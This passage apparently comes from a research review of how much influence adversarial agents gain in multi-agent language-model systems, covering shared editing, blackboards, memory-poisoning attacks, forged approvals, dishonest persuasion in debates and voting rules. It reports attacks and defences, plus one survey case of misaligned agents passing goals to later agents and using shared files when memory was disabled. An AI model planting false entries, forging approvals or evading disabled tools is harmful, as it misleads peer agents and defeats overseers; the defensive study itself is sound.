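If each agent picks a file at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is 20% for two agents and five files, and 96% for five agents and five files. Letting agents claim files gives the fastest agent control over the files it reserves. In Cho and Lee's system, however, an agent can still edit a file that another has claimed, and in two of the six runs they checked for this, agents fixed bugs in each other's files. A strict lock would stop an adversarial agent from editing an honest agent's file, but it would also stop honest agents from correcting the adversarial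 agent's file.

The full system clearly beat the rule that kept the later version. Its advantage over instructions alone could be due to chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the claiming tools themselves help. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

### Agents that can only suggest changes

In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) tested an editor in which AI agents, running on GPT-4o mini, could comment on the text but not change it. Thirty people in 14 teams used it for a week. A person could ask an agent for help with a selected passage, or give it a task for the whole document and let it choose where to comment.

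Agents posted 376 comments while carrying out document-wide tasks, but people accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that an agent started, compared with 136 that answered a person's comment. The approval rule gave people the final say, and the passages they chose largely determined where the agents had any effect. Even so, about a quarter of participants didn't feel in control of the text.

A person can still shape a text when an agent has the right to edit it. In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) studied 14 graduate students using a system that lets a person and an agent edit a document at the same time. Participants felt more ownership of the result when the agent kept asking for their ideas and choices than when they used an ordinary assistant with the same editing rights. A feeling of ownership is only indirect evidence of influence, though, because an agent can ask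 many questions and still determine most of the content.

### One drafter and many critics

Human mediators sometimes keep the parties from editing at all. In the single negotiating text procedure, a mediator writes a draft, collects each side's criticisms, revises the draft and repeats this until no further improvement seems possible. At the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel in 1978, American mediators went through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The mediator decides which criticisms to act on. At the end, the parties can accept the final draft or let the talks fail, which is the same kind of choice the voters face in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

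*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Participants, usually in groups of five, first write their opinions on a political question privately. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows participants the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised statements for another ranking.

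In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained and paid for success but weren't professionals, and this test had no round of criticism. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

Criticism also gave dissenters more influence. Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into vectors and measured where each group statement stood between the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority's more often than towards the minority's.

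The voting rule limits what one participant can gain by exaggerating. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding up the strength of people's preferences could reward those who overstate them, while a ranking records only the order of preferences. The rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting their supporters' votes.

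The system has more influence than any participant, because people can rank only the statements it shows them. If every statement leaves out a point, the ranking can't restore it, and a participant has to hope that the next draft takes up their criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a common theme in critiques of the Habermas Machine, that people's endorsement isn't enough and they must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a statement represents them. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so a person's influence also depends on how faithfully their representative conveys their views.

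### How to measure one agent's influence on a text

Few experiments measure how much a single agent changes a jointly edited text. Cho and Lee scored the finished programs, and Lehmann and colleagues counted accepted suggestions. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer by varying the share of AI agents in groups that settled on a common description. But the participants exchanged messages in pairs and had no shared document.

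Counting each agent's surviving words would be a poor way to measure its influence on the text. An agent can reverse a rule by deleting the word "not", which adds nothing to its count. The count can also overstate influence, because an agent that writes half the text may have written only what the others would have written anyway.

The data policy could be a better test. Four agents would have fixed ideals of 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and the experimenter would set the fifth agent's ideal to 50 in half the runs and 90 in the other half. The difference in the average final number between the two halves would measure the fifth agent's influence. If the current rule is 20 days, Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts a difference of 30 days when the fifth agent writes a draft the others can't amend, and no difference under free amendment. If edits apply at once and the fifth agent always makes the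 last one, the difference could be the full 40 days.

The experimenter would repeat this with the fifth agent as first drafter, ordinary editor, approver and last editor in turn, and under each rule for merging edits. About 93 runs per condition would give 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, to detect a difference between a 30% and a 50% chance that the fifth agent gets its number. The experimenter should also count the runs in which the agents never finish, and record changes to the rest of the policy, since an agent may give way on the number of days in return for another clause.

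## Who has influence on a shared blackboard?

On a blackboard, agents post separate entries instead of editing one text. An entry affects the result only if another agent reads it and builds on it, so an agent's influence depends partly on the rules for which entries get read and which agent acts next. The design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s.

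### How a hypothesis won in Hearsay-II

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman et al., 1980) describes a system of thirteen specialist programs, called knowledge sources, that each handled one part of the problem, such as recognising syllables or checking grammar. They communicated only through the blackboard, where they posted hypotheses about what the speaker had said, each with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. When a new hypothesis met a program's conditions for contributing, that program joined a queue. A scheduler repeatedly ran the queued program whose contribution it estimated to be most useful.

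In one example, the speaker asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" An early program posted 90 candidate words, which included four of the six spoken words but not "Feigenbaum." The table shows how that name got into the accepted sentence.

| Step | What happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A program joined candidate words into four starting fragments, including "and Feldman" | 90 |
| 14 | Two programs listed 100 words that could precede "and Feldman" and rejected 76 that didn't fit the sound; "Feigenbaum" rated highest of the rest | 80 |
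| 16 | Another program posted "Feigenbaum and Feldman" | 85 |
| 18 | It added "by" | 84 |
| 25 | It added "any" and merged the result with "are any" to make a full sentence | 85 |
| 26 | A stopping program deactivated several dozen weaker rivals | |
| 38 | Further search found nothing better, and the stopping program accepted the sentence | 85 |

"Feigenbaum" reached the blackboard only because "and Feldman" was already there and the scheduler chose to extend it. Another starting fragment, "Shaw and Marvin", was also grammatical and had a rating of 75. No program rejected this fragment, but it went no further because the scheduler never ran the program that would have extended it.

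The scheduler had a large effect on accuracy. In one test, Hearsay-II got 29% of sentences wrong with the scheduler and 48% when it ran the waiting programs in no particular order. In another, the error rate was 33% when the search could start anywhere in the sentence and 53% when it had to work from left to right.

Choosing what to ignore also risks discarding the right answer. HARPY, a system from the same university, had no blackboard and compared speech with a single network of all permitted sentences. It was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test. Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons, including that Hearsay-II had to discard partial answers sooner and was more likely to lose the right one.

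### Blackboards for language models

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*. A main agent has to write a program that answers a question, but first it needs the right data from among as many as 1,556 files. It posts a request for the data on the blackboard. Helper agents, each responsible for a group of files, decide for themselves whether they can answer, and another helper searches the web.

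In the comparison system, a central coordinator chose which helpers to call and gave them tasks. The table shows average success on three sets of questions.

| Model | Central coordinator | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much per question as the other system and took about as long. Because Salemi and colleagues didn't give the two systems equal budgets, some of the gain may come from more helpers examining each request.

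When helpers can volunteer, they decide whether to respond to a request instead of waiting for a coordinator to choose them. A helper can then contribute even if a coordinator might have misjudged what it knows and never called it. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they supplied every file the question needed. But the main agent still words the requests, chooses which replies to use and writes the final program. The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so helpers can't influence one another.

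In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) let agents read one another's public entries. A language model picks the agents for each round. A "cleaner" agent deletes messages it considers useless or redundant, and a "decider" agent can end the process with its own answer.

The system averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions with a mix of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen alone, with step-by-step reasoning, scored 80.1%. The average was also 81.7% when the final answer was the agents' answer most similar to all the others, instead of the decider's. The decider's power therefore made little difference when the agents were honest. But a dishonest cleaner could delete correct entries before other agents used them.

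### Why some entries have more influence

A direct message reaches only its recipients, while a blackboard entry can reach every agent that reads the board later. Suppose five agents work for ten rounds and each reads the whole board at the start of every round. A message to one agent gets one reading. An entry posted in round *t* gets up to:

readings = 4 × (10 − *t*)

An entry posted in round 1 is read 36 times, and one posted in round 9 is read four times. The early entry can also determine what the other agents look for, as "and Feldman" did.

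Entries can also outlast the task. Yang and colleagues point out that shared state can revive an influence after the original exchange has ended. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with misaligned goals stored those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the experimenters disabled the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

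Frequent posting matters most when the board is too long to read in full. If five agents post four entries each and a reader sees five entries at random, each agent has a 72% chance that the reader sees at least one of its entries. If one agent posts 20 entries and the others still post four, that agent's chance rises to 99%, and on average it supplies 56% of what the reader sees.

Real systems rarely choose entries at random. They usually retrieve the entries most similar to the current question, according to *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending agents' memory. An entry on a common topic may therefore be retrieved repeatedly. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that plant false entries, and found that agents designed to write and retrieve more aggressively were easier to exploit.

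When two entries conflict, the rule for choosing between them can also favour one agent. In a code sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each entry records its author, time and confidence, and the entry with the higher confidence wins. Confidence defaults to 1.0, so an agent that never lowers it beats an honest agent that reports 0.9. Hearsay-II avoided this by having a separate program rate the hypotheses.

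When agents reuse each other's entries, it can be hard to see where a claim came from. Suppose agent 1 posts a wrong figure, and agents 2 and 3 each repeat it in their own summaries. Agent 4 sees three entries that agree, although only one agent supplied the figure. Agent 4 can't tell this from the names on the entries, because the summaries carry the names of agents 2 and 3. Hearsay-II linked each hypothesis to the ones that supported it, so a change to one could carry through to everything built on it. A language-model blackboard needs similar links so that readers can recognise repeated evidence.

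### What attacks did in Terrarium

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built *Terrarium*, a test environment in which agents coordinate through blackboards. In its three tasks, ten agents schedule meetings, eight manage household energy use, and six choose outfits that suit their own and one another's preferences. Each agent has private information, and the software scores the group's combined result.

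Nakamura and colleagues tested attacks on meeting scheduling with GPT-4.1 mini. The attacks aimed to worsen the schedule, extract private information or stop the agents from working.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Schedule score of 81.8 out of 100 |
| One adversarial agent | Schedule score of 81.7 |
| Outsider tampers with communication once, twice or three times | Schedule scores of 80.8, 80.6 and 79.1 |
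| Extracting private information | Agents disclosed it with 100% accuracy |
| Overloading agents with text | Errors in all 30 runs |

The drops in the schedule score were not significant. For this task, a loss of 0.1 points doesn't support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system. One likely reason for the small effect is that each meeting has an owner who sets its time. Other agents can post misleading messages, but they can't change the owner's choice directly.

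The other two attacks didn't require control over any decision. In the privacy test, an agent passed on another agent's private information against its instructions. Overloading the agents took only a fraction of the resources that the task did, and that attack needed fewer resources as more agents took part. An attack on a blackboard can therefore do serious harm while barely changing the group's decisions.

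A false entry planted in shared memory can affect a decision only if agents retrieve it and act on it. *SMSR* cites an attack called MINJA that planted such entries about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and Claude, but that figure measures only how often the entries got in.

### Limiting who can write, how much and for how long

The simplest protection is to give agents only the access they need. In Terrarium, each board has a fixed set of members, and agents can add messages but not delete them. With fewer members on a board, fewer agents see a false entry, but an agent may also miss a useful fact it needs. Banning deletion protects accurate entries but also keeps false ones on the board.

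Another option is to keep new entries private until they pass a check. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAPLE-Guard*, a system that checks entries when an agent writes them, when software retrieves them, when they move from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses them. In a test where agents chose actions in everyday apps, checking at all four points protected the group 88.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for checking only at retrieval.

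MAPLE-Guard also deals with lost authorship. An entry based on an untrusted source inherits part of that source's risk, so rewriting a claim doesn't remove all of the risk. This works only if the memory software records writers and sources correctly.

After each task, the system adjusts its trust in the entries that agents used, adding 0.03 if the task succeeded and subtracting 0.05 if it failed. An entry used in ten successful tasks gains 0.30, and six failures would cancel that gain. Because every entry used in a task gets the same adjustment, a false entry can gain trust without having helped. The reported results also depend on feedback from evaluators who knew the correct answers, and a working system usually lacks such feedback.

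An agent's good record doesn't guarantee that it will behave well later. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes agents that behave normally for a long time and then start posting false entries. It lists an unusual volume of posts as one warning sign.

A posting limit would stop an agent from crowding out the others. With a limit of four entries in the earlier example, the frequent poster's share falls from 56% back to 20%. But an agent with more evidence than the others may run out of entries. In Hearsay-II, separate programs limited how many words and fragments the other programs could post, and raised the limits when the search stalled. These limits were meant to save computing time, so they aren't evidence that posting limits stop adversaries.

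Expiry reduces the advantage of posting early. If entries disappear after two rounds in the ten-round example, an entry from round 1 gets eight readings instead of 36. But the group may lose a fact that it needs in round 7, and a false claim can survive in a summary after the original entry expires, unless summaries expire along with their sources.

Recording authorship makes it easier to find the agent responsible for an attack. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) had agents produce a signed record of every action. An auditor examining these records detected 98% of attacks and identified the agent responsible, and the signing caused negligible delay. The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B in a system where agents passed tasks directly to one another, so the result may not carry over to a blackboard. An audit also can't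 undo harm already done.

### Checking permission before an agent acts

A separate check can stop a false entry from leading to a harmful action. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents that shared a record of their work. A supervisor assigned each task, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the action, and an executor carried it out on a database of emails. The researcher and validator ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

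In the first attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a program that always wrote a forged approval into the shared record. With no further checks in place, the executor carried out the unsafe action in every trial. This shows that an executor that trusts the shared record gives whoever writes the approval full control over the action. The attack doesn't test how easily a language model can be fooled, because the replacement program never consulted one.

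Safin and colleagues then added two checks. The first required a signed, single-use approval that was valid for only one task. The second compared the action with a separate policy that listed what was allowed. They tested each check against an attacker who had the signing key.

| Check before execution | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed approval only | 100% |
| Separate policy only | 0% |
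| Both | 0% |

The signature failed because the attacker had the key and could sign its own forgeries. Signatures should still help against an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that. The policy worked because it checked only the proposed action and ignored the shared record. The validator remained compromised, but it could no longer cause an unsafe action by itself.

This protection depends on how good the policy is. The first version of the policy copied the safety labels that the experimenters used to score the results, so it was bound to give the right answer. A second version, written without those labels, also blocked every unsafe action. However, the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks, and a real policy would have to cover actions its writers hadn't anticipated.

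The checks blocked no safe tasks in the first attack. A second attack placed a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it became so cautious that it also rejected 49% of the safe ones. An outsider could therefore disrupt the group's work without getting any harmful action approved.

An observer, an extra model call that removed forged claims before the validator saw them, reduced these wrongful rejections to 7%. The validator then approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks across three runs, and the policy blocked all three. The forged approvals were easy to spot, so the observer might do worse against subtler ones.

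## How far can one dishonest agent persuade the others?

A forged approval works only if another agent trusts the record. In a discussion, an adversarial agent can argue for a wrong answer until the others adopt it, but it can't write their answers for them.

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with three copies of one model. The copies discussed multiple-choice questions in simultaneous rounds and revised their answers twice. One copy had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and the table averages results across these four areas.

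| Model | One honest agent, first answer | Vote on first answers | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.0% | 47.4% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% | 37.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 49.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 52.6% | 43.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% |

The group's votes before and after discussion both include the adversarial agent's vote. With GPT-3.5, discussion lowered the group's accuracy by 24 points, in addition to any loss caused by the adversarial agent's first vote. Compared with discussions among three honest agents, accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 points lower, depending on the model and the questions.

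The average accuracy of GPT-4o groups hardly changed. They lost about six points each on general knowledge and medicine, and gained on the other two sets. But on general knowledge, the GPT-4o adversary gave the right answer in a third of first rounds despite its instructions, so the test may overstate how well these groups would resist an adversary that consistently argued for wrong answers. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the adversary stronger arguments on the misconception questions, the change in accuracy over the discussion worsened by about seven points with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

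*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara et al., 2026) reports a similar range. One persuasive adversarial agent lowered overall accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The rise in agreement is better evidence of persuasion, because an agent can lower accuracy with its vote alone but can't produce agreement unless others join it. Giving the adversary retrieved documents to cite could make flawed arguments more credible, even when the documents were poor.

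### What arguing adds to a vote

In the five-agent example, the group is right 65.2% of the time when one agent always votes for B and nobody changes an answer. Suppose the agents talk before voting, and in each round the adversarial agent has a 10% chance of winning over each honest agent that still favours A. The group is then right 52.8% of the time after one round and 32.8% after three. Persuasion can therefore do more damage than the adversarial agent's vote, even though each attempt usually fails, because the agent can try to persuade all four honest agents and try again each round.

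This calculation leaves out conformity. Once one honest agent has switched, the others see two agents supporting B, one of which did not argue for it at the start. The calculation also leaves out honest agents persuading one another of the right answer, which would counter the dishonest agent's influence.

The two votes in the table come close to a direct comparison between voting and discussion under attack, since they use the same agents and questions. But there is no control in which the honest agents reconsider their answers without reading the adversary's messages. Batra and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B agents became less accurate when they reconsidered alone, so for weaker models, some of the accuracy that seems lost to persuasion may be lost because the model was asked again.

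The vote itself did less damage than the usual formula predicts. If errors were independent and the adversary were always wrong, the GPT-3.5 groups would have been right about 31% of the time, but Amayuelas and colleagues measured 47.4%. The honest copies' errors were probably correlated, and the adversary sometimes answered correctly.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy using only the honest agents' answers. Groups of three agents worked on hard mathematics problems for five rounds, all under the same length limit. Three honest Llama 3.1 70B agents reached a final accuracy of 42%. Replacing one of them with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent raised accuracy to 71%, while replacing one with an adversarial agent on that same model lowered it to 22%.

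Scores were therefore 20 points lower with the adversarial agent than with another Llama agent, and 49 points lower than with an honest agent running the same model as the adversary. The second comparison is the relevant one for a developer whose trusted outside model turns out to be compromised. But it probably exaggerates the effect on the Llama agents, because the 71% appears to include the stronger model's own answers.

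### One decider and five advisers

In some systems, one agent collects the others' opinions and answers the user, without any discussion among the agents. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup by giving a deciding agent the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and varying how many peers argued for the same wrong answer. All six agents ran on the same model. The table gives the decider's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question.

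| Adversarial peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 57.9% | 46.6% | 41.6% |
| 1 | 58.9% | 57.1% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 53.9% | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.4% | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 35.6% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 19.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

A single adversarial peer made almost no difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once adversarial peers became the majority. This was also true of a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When it made the decision on questions about race whose answers were stated in the text, accuracy fell from 99.5% with no adversaries to 88.4% with three and 71.7% with five.

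Ko and colleagues didn't test a plain vote among the peers, but part of the comparison can be worked out from the design. If three of the five peers back the same wrong answer, they win every majority vote, so accuracy would be zero. The deciding agent was still right up to 49% of the time, even though its prompt favoured conformity by instructing it to choose based on the other agents' responses and not to explain its reasons.

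Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same protection in *MADBench*, where five GPT-4o agents held a discussion and a separate model call read their final responses and wrote the group's answer. When three of the five colluded, the group's answer changed from right to wrong on only 28.3% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. Of the honest agents that started out right, 3.3% switched to a wrong answer. So most of the damage came from the final step, where the model read three wrong responses from the colluding agents and two responses from the honest ones.

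Discussion gave less protection when agents could take actions as well as give answers. In one case in *MADBench*, the agents had permission only to update an address, but an attack on the group led to an unauthorised payment, while the same attack on a single agent did not.

### Ability, length and style

Ko and colleagues next changed the adversaries' models. A decider running Qwen2.5 7B with three adversarial peers scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries ran the same model and 22.6% when they ran the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o adversaries lowered accuracy only to 25.2%, although GPT-4o is generally more capable than either Qwen model. The decider may be more easily swayed by text from its own model family. With one adversary instead of three, the stronger Qwen model lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than the weaker one.

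Longer arguments helped a lone adversary on some questions and hardly at all on others. Ko and colleagues let the adversary write three paragraphs while the honest peers wrote one sentence each. On a test of social bias, where the text stated the right answer, the accuracy of the deciding agent, Qwen2.5 14B, fell by about ten points. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, it fell by 0.7 points. Ko and colleagues compare the effect of a long argument to that of adding adversaries, but the MMLU-Pro result doesn't support this comparison.

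Changing the adversaries' style of argument hurt only the larger of two models. When three adversaries stressed their expertise or presented their case as formal logic, Qwen2.5 14B was less accurate on knowledge questions than when they used plain arguments. Emotional language also lowered its accuracy, but mainly on bias questions where the text left the answer open. On those questions, all three styles lowered accuracy by up to seven points. Qwen2.5 7B did no worse than with plain arguments, and occasionally did slightly better.

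These adversaries were ordinary models following a prompt. In the discussions reported in *Persuasion from Within* (2026), by contrast, the adversary was trained to persuade, and it cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. It did the most damage when it was connected to every honest agent and less when it could reach only two. Of the six models tested as honest agents, only Gemma 3 12B was unaffected. Because a trained adversary can do this much damage, the mild losses from prompted adversaries are poor evidence of safety.

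A protocol's visibility rules also affect persuasion. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering hold their initial beliefs more firmly, and that these models become far more persuasive when the protocol shares their reasoning with other agents. Showing everyone's full reasoning makes an honest agent's mistake easier to find, but it also gives a dishonest agent more text to persuade with.

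### How large a committed minority has to be

An adversarial agent can also sway a group without arguing, by never changing its behaviour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this in populations of 24 or 48 agents. In each turn, the software paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of two names. Both agents gained points if the names matched and lost points if the names differed. Each agent's memory held only its last few encounters. Neither name was correct, and the agents had no information that they belonged to a larger population.

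Each population settled on one name when left alone. Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement and added committed agents that always used the other name. In experiments with people, such a convention has been overturned when about 25% of the group was committed to an alternative. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B.

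Two per cent of 48 agents is a single agent. That agent succeeded because the population was already inclined to leave its existing convention. Each model had a stronger name that its populations tended to settle on, even when individual agents showed no preference at first. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Overturning the stronger name took a larger committed group.

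The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to what one stubborn agent can do in general. The Llama 3 70B agents also had shorter memories than the others (three encounters instead of five), which probably made their conventions easier to change. And no evidence favors one name over another, whereas an agent defending a correct answer can give reasons for it. The result is most relevant to choices a group makes by habit, such as which file format or label to use.

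### Which defences have worked?

Agents already give private first answers in most of these experiments. Those in the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues and by Nilayam and colleagues answered before reading anything from the others, and their groups still lost accuracy. Private answers protect a decision only if the protocol counts them. The GPT-3.5 groups would have been right 47.4% of the time instead of 23.1% if they had kept the vote on their first answers. However, a protocol that counts only first answers loses any benefit of discussion. On the legal questions, GPT-4o groups improved from 58.1% to 66.9% during discussion, despite the adversary.

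An equal length limit would prevent an agent from gaining influence by writing more than the others. Ko and colleagues' ten-point effect came from a peer that wrote about 250 words while the others wrote one sentence. But the adversarial agent in Nilayam and colleagues' mathematics groups still did great damage under the same length limit as the other agents.

Limiting the number of rounds gives a dishonest agent fewer chances to persuade the others. In Amayuelas and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, the groups' average accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.7% after one exchange and to 23.1% after two, so stopping after the first would have prevented about half of the loss. Continuing for up to nine rounds didn't help the groups recover, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy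 fell by about the same proportion over the rounds. Kraidia and colleagues also found that neither more agents nor more rounds reliably reduced the harm.

Weighting agents by track record looks promising, but it only partly limits a dishonest agent's influence. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that scores the team's answer after each task and adjusts each agent's credibility according to its contribution. If the scoring is accurate, an agent that keeps arguing for wrong answers loses weight. However, lowering the weight of its vote doesn't undo its persuasion, because the agents it has won over still vote at full weight. In the three-round calculation above, ignoring the adversarial agent's vote raises the group's accuracy from 32.8% to 51.5% (with ties settled by a coin toss). Without the persuasion, a vote among the four honest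 agents would be right 78.4% of the time. The weights therefore have to limit what agents read as well as how much each vote counts.

The easiest defence is to warn the honest agents that others might be trying to mislead them, but it is a weak one. When Amayuelas and colleagues tried it, accuracy on the misconception questions generally rose, but not for every model, and they concluded that a warning was insufficient. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tests a similar warning to a team leader with a misleading adviser. The outcome also depended heavily on the rest of the leader's instructions, the task and the agents' names, so a warning that works in one system may fail in another.

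Two defences did better. The first is to include an honest agent that runs on a different model. In Nilayam and colleagues' tests on groups with an adversarial Llama agent, at least one honest agent gave up a correct answer on 30.8% of the problems that all the honest agents had initially solved. When an honest gpt-oss-120b agent replaced one of the Llama agents, this share fell to 6.1%. With GPT-4.1 on the same kind of problem, it fell only from 9.1% to 5.4%. Because gpt-oss-120b was also better at maths than the Llama agents, ability may explain part of the improvement.

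The second defence is training. In *Persuasion from Within*, agents that had trained against an earlier version of the insider scored 68.8% under its attack, compared with 71.3% without an attack. Under a different attack, they scored 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents. This is the strongest result for any of the defences, but it covers only two attacks, and an adversary could train against the defended agents.

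### The cost of ignoring an honest dissenter

Agents that never change their answers can't be misled or corrected. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures both outcomes for GPT-4o, which answered MMLU-Pro questions and then faced three turns of persuasion from one partner. Its accuracy started at 55.9%, rose to 93.5% when the partner argued for the right answer, and fell to 27.3% when the partner argued for a wrong one.

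A fully stubborn GPT-4o would have stayed at 55.9%, which is better only if the partner is likely enough to be dishonest:

break-even probability = gain from an honest partner ÷ (gain from an honest partner + loss from a dishonest one)

The gain is 37.7 points and the loss 28.5, so ignoring the partner is better only if it is dishonest more than 57% of the time. The same formula applied to final accuracy in Nilayam and colleagues' Llama groups gives 59%. They calculate a much higher figure, about 98%, because they use the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. That share was already 89% in the all-Llama groups, so an adversary could raise it only slightly, even while halving accuracy.

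Both of these break-even points are too favorable to the newcomer, because the honest partner in the GPT-4o test always argued for the right answer, and real dissenters are sometimes wrong. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three honest agents, one of which, running on Grok 4.20, changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. Another agent cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict. Yet Grok was among the less accurate of the three, so its firmness did not indicate whether it was right.

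Always siding with the majority fails when its members share an error. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) proposes deciding when to overturn a majority by looking at how the agents behaved during the discussion as well as how they voted. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that models trained on examples of good and bad persuasion resisted misinformation while still accepting corrections. The tests used trivia questions to which the trainers knew the answers.

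## Can one agent stop the group from agreeing?

An adversarial agent can steer the group towards a wrong answer or block it from reaching any answer. If the group needs the agent's consent, the agent can block without persuading anyone. A stalemate may be enough for the adversary, for example when several agents have to approve an urgent security fix. Rules that make steering harder usually make blocking easier, which is why Coleman's index of the power to prevent action is highest under unanimity.

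### How many votes a decision needs

In the five-agent example, A is correct and each honest agent votes for it 70% of the time. The table shows the results of a single vote without discussion, when a decision needs three, four or five matching votes.

| Votes needed | Fifth agent | A chosen | B chosen | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| 3 | Always votes for B | 65.2% | 34.8% | 0% |
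| 4 | Honest | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% |
| 4 | Always votes for B | 24.0% | 8.4% | 67.6% |
| 5 | Honest | 16.8% | 0.2% | 83.0% |
| 5 | Always votes for B | 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Requiring four votes instead of three makes wrong decisions under attack much rarer, but the group then fails to decide about two-thirds of the time. Much of that stalemate comes from honest disagreement, since five honest agents also fail to decide in 44.1% of cases. Under the four-vote rule, an agent that aims only for a stalemate can block a decision 75.2% of the time by voting last and opposing whatever most of the others chose.

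If a decision needs *q* of *n* votes, any *n* − *q* + 1 agents can block it, and a lone adversary needs *q* − 1 honest votes to pass its own answer. Raising *q* by one means the adversary needs one more honest vote, but blocking takes one fewer agent.

### What the theory of Byzantine agreement promises

Computer scientists were studying this problem long before language models existed. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three standard requirements for a group of computers that must agree. A correct participant must have proposed the chosen value (validity), all correct participants must choose the same value (agreement), and they must all choose eventually (termination). An agent that blocks the group threatens termination, while one that steers it threatens validity.

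The problem is hardest when a faulty agent can send different messages to different agents. Suppose three agents must either release a program or hold it back, and they communicate only in pairs. Agent 1 votes to release it and agent 2 votes to hold it. Agent 3 is faulty and tells each of the others that it votes the same way they do. Agent 1 now counts two votes for release, and agent 2 counts two for holding. They can't resolve this by telling each other what agent 3 said, because when agent 2 reports that agent 3 voted to hold, agent 1 can't tell which of them is lying.

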